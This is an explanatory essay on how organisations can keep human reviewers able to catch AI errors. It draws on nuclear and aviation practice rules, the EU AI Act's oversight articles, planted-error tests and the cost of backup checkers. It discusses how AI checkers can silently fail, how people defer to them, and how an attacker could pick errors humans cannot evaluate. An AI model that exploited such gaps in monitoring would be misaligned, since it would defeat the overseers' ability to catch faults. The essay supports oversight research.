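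Nuclear plant operators get little practice with emergencies on ordinary shifts, so under the standard training programme they practise for losses of coolant and electrical power every year, and for failed nuclear instruments and faulty automatic controls every two years. They can use a simulator for events that would be impractical or dangerous to create in a real plant. The regulator may approve a different programme if the plant bases it on a systematic analysis of the job. The regulator was also planning to revise its licensing rules, according to NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026).

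Airline pilots have a simpler rule. They must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft, or in an approved simulator, within the past 90 days. Those who haven't must make three under supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. eCFR's *Pilot qualification* doesn't specify how much of each takeoff or landing a pilot must fly by hand.

In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly manually. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA had no way to tell how often pilots did so. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but had no industry-wide analysis to confirm this.

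The auditors visited nine airlines. Only two analysed how much their pilots used autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying under normal conditions. One of the two that discouraged it allowed manual flying only in "low-threat" environments, but its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

Pilots' own accounts of how they flew were not a reliable substitute for measuring their skill. The DOT Office of Inspector General cites a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. When tested with only basic instruments, the pilots' average scores across manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 out of 5, below the 4 required by the FAA's standard.

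The audit also covered monitoring, the part of a pilot's job most like checking AI output. Only 5 of 19 simulator training plans specifically mentioned it. FAA inspectors said they didn't know how to assess it, beyond listening to what pilots called out during a flight. Industry experts suggested measuring whether pilots noticed changes to the autopilot settings, which is much like planting an error in code to see whether a reviewer finds it.

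The FAA adopted a rule to add manual manoeuvres to simulator training by 2019. Its later guidance in *Flightpath Management* (2022) is voluntary, as is a bulletin from the European regulator EASA on balancing automation with manual flying.

The nuclear rules are a better model for AI oversight than the landing rule because they combine regular practice with tests and rehearsals of rare failures. But neither rule establishes how much practice a person needs to detect a particular fault. The required numbers of shifts and landings are administrative minimums that could be too low for some skills and higher than needed for others.

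### What European law will require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need (European Commission, *Article 26*).

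Neither provision applies yet, because the EU postponed both in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Under the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, as amended, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the law treats as high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or education. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, according to an annotated copy of the Act's *Article 26*. An AI system that writes ordinary software or mathematical proofs would probably not count as high-risk.

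Gan and Gan note that the law doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work. It also doesn't specify how to verify that they could manage without an automated component. Under these articles, a company could appoint a highly qualified reviewer in 2027 and never test whether that person could still find a fault alone in 2032. A regulator might decide that "necessary competence" includes continuing practice, but the text sets no minimum for it.

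*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, proposes that overseers should have to demonstrate that they can override a system, and that institutions should require regular practice without AI. Both ideas are sensible, but the article overstates the aviation rules when it supports the second by saying pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. US airlines must include manual flying in simulator training, but the FAA has mostly encouraged it on ordinary flights.

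An overseer with legal competence also needs to be able to act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. A reviewer who can still find faults needs enough time to look for them and the authority to stop a release.

### Ways to keep people in practice

Mitchell and colleagues list many possible measures, several of which organisations could combine with ordinary work. The history of compilers and proof checkers suggests another, which is to pay people to maintain the tools everyone else uses for checking.

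| Measure | What it could preserve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planting known errors in work for review | The habit of looking for faults, and a record of which ones people catch | It covers only the kinds of error somebody thought to plant |
| Scheduling reviews without AI | The ability to find and diagnose faults alone | It is slow, and people may use AI anyway |
| Paying for training posts | A supply of new experts | It helps only after trainees have become competent |
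| Paying maintainers of checking tools | The knowledge needed to repair and improve shared tools | It doesn't provide reviewers for each new program |

Planted errors are the most useful of these for measurement, because the organisation knows the right answers. For AI-written research, Gan and Gan suggest adding a sign error or an unsuitable statistical test to analyses that people have already verified. Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers who miss planted errors take a break, move to another task or receive more training.

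These tests need many cases. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error in d′ is about 0.25 for people who catch half of the errors at a 5% false-alarm rate. Expressed as a true detection rate, that uncertainty spans about 31% to 69%. This is precise enough to show that people are far below a 90% target, but not to detect a small decline from one period to the next. Teams can pool their results, though a good average could hide one very weak reviewer.

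The same cases can reveal problems with the checker. If its score falls on new work, it may have stopped recognising some kinds of fault, even though it still seems to work normally. If people using the checker do worse than the separate scores of person and checker predict, they may be making the same errors as the checker or deferring to it too readily.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that managers could use people's attention scores for surveillance or performance ratings. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at finding real ones. An organisation could reduce this problem by changing the errors often and asking people outside the review team to write them.

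Scheduled reviews without AI test people's skills and give them practice. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating staff between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. An easier option is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. This exercises some of the same skills, and the team still benefits from AI afterwards.

Gan and Gan would adapt the nuclear rules by requiring a minimum amount of unaided checking, testing people regularly, and supervising those who fall below the minimum until they are ready to return. They would base the minimum on the errors people need to detect rather than on hours. This is a better rule, but an organisation can't set the minimum until it knows how quickly its reviewers lose skill. It would also have to make sure that people worked unaided.

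Training posts provide replacements for experienced reviewers, who eventually leave. Gan and Gan count trainees who will qualify during an outage towards the reserve, but not a plan to hire trainees later. If the trainees' job consists of accepting an AI's suggestions, however, they may not learn to check them.

Paying a few maintainers could help many people. OpenSSL before Heartbleed and the Lean checker con-leche each relied heavily on one person. Paying people to maintain proof checkers, compiler tests and reproducible builds would make this work less dependent on luck. It would also preserve different skills from those taught in FFmpeg's assembly lessons, which mainly train people to make video software faster.

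Organisations would still need to find out whether any of this works. Mitchell and colleagues present an inventory but don't test it as a whole. Gan and Gan propose introducing a checking tool to teams in random order and repeatedly testing their unaided performance. Researchers could also give extra training to randomly chosen teams. If those teams kept their skills and the others didn't, that would be much better evidence that the training works than a count of course hours.

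### What would be cheaper than a human reserve?

The cost depends heavily on what share of errors people must be able to catch. In the simulation, ensuring that they can always catch at least half during an outage adds nothing to the costs of the organisations with the two weaker checkers and about 15% to those of the organisation with the strongest. But catching 99% at a 5% false-alarm rate takes a trained skill of 15.5, more than six times what the middle organisation has.

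For minor errors, a small reserve may be reasonable, even though more failures will occur during outages. But a company may also keep too little because other people suffer most of the harm. When Gan and Gan make the middle organisation bear only 30% of the harm, its trained skill falls from 2.46 to 0.57, and the share of errors it catches when the checker fails falls from 50% to 23%. This is a good argument for legal minimums where a software failure would mainly hurt people outside the company.

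A second AI checker could be much cheaper. If it adds 6.25 to d′² and keeps working when the first one fails, people need a trained skill of only 8.56 − 0.25 − 6.25 = 2.06 to reach the 90% target. The middle organisation already has this much skill. For a lot of ordinary software, buying a second checker would probably make more sense than keeping many people in constant practice.

But this calculation assumes that the two checkers make independent errors. If they rely on the same incorrect reference material, the second will catch fewer of the errors the first missed than you would expect from its separate score. They could also fail together because they use the same cloud provider. Somebody has to test the combination on cases with known answers and investigate what both miss. A second checker can therefore replace much of the routine reviewing, but people are still needed who can tell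 whether its errors are independent of the first's.

An organisation can also reject more work or pause the service. If 20 of 1,000 code changes were faulty, reviewers at the organisation with the strongest checker would catch about 4 of them at the start of an outage and wrongly reject 49 sound changes. If they rejected anything moderately suspicious, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%, they would catch about 10 but wrongly reject 196. At a 20% false-alarm rate, meeting the 90% target takes a trained skill of only 4.26.

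Stopping all releases when the checker fails would keep every new fault out of the product, and a company can often delay a new feature without harming anyone. But it may not be able to delay an urgent security repair, and a hospital can't always postpone a diagnosis until its software works again. Pausing also depends on somebody knowing that the checker has failed. If it keeps approving work after it stops detecting a certain fault, nobody has an obvious reason to pause.

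The hardest objection is that AI may make errors that no practical amount of training would teach a person to detect. The World Economic Forum mentions a test of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts score roughly 65% and the leading model of 2026 scores about 94%. This gap makes it doubtful that experts could reliably correct the model by solving every problem themselves, though they may be better at checking answers than their scores suggest, since checking can be easier than answering.

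Gan and Gan explicitly exclude errors that humans can't evaluate, and their guarantees don't cover kinds of error that nobody has specified. An attacker could choose such an error, or produce more attempts than people could inspect. If reviewers can't tell faulty work from sound work even after training, their d′ is zero, and an organisation gains nothing by employing more of them for that task. The organisation would then have to either require the AI to supply something people can check, such as a formal proof of a readable statement, or not rely on the result.
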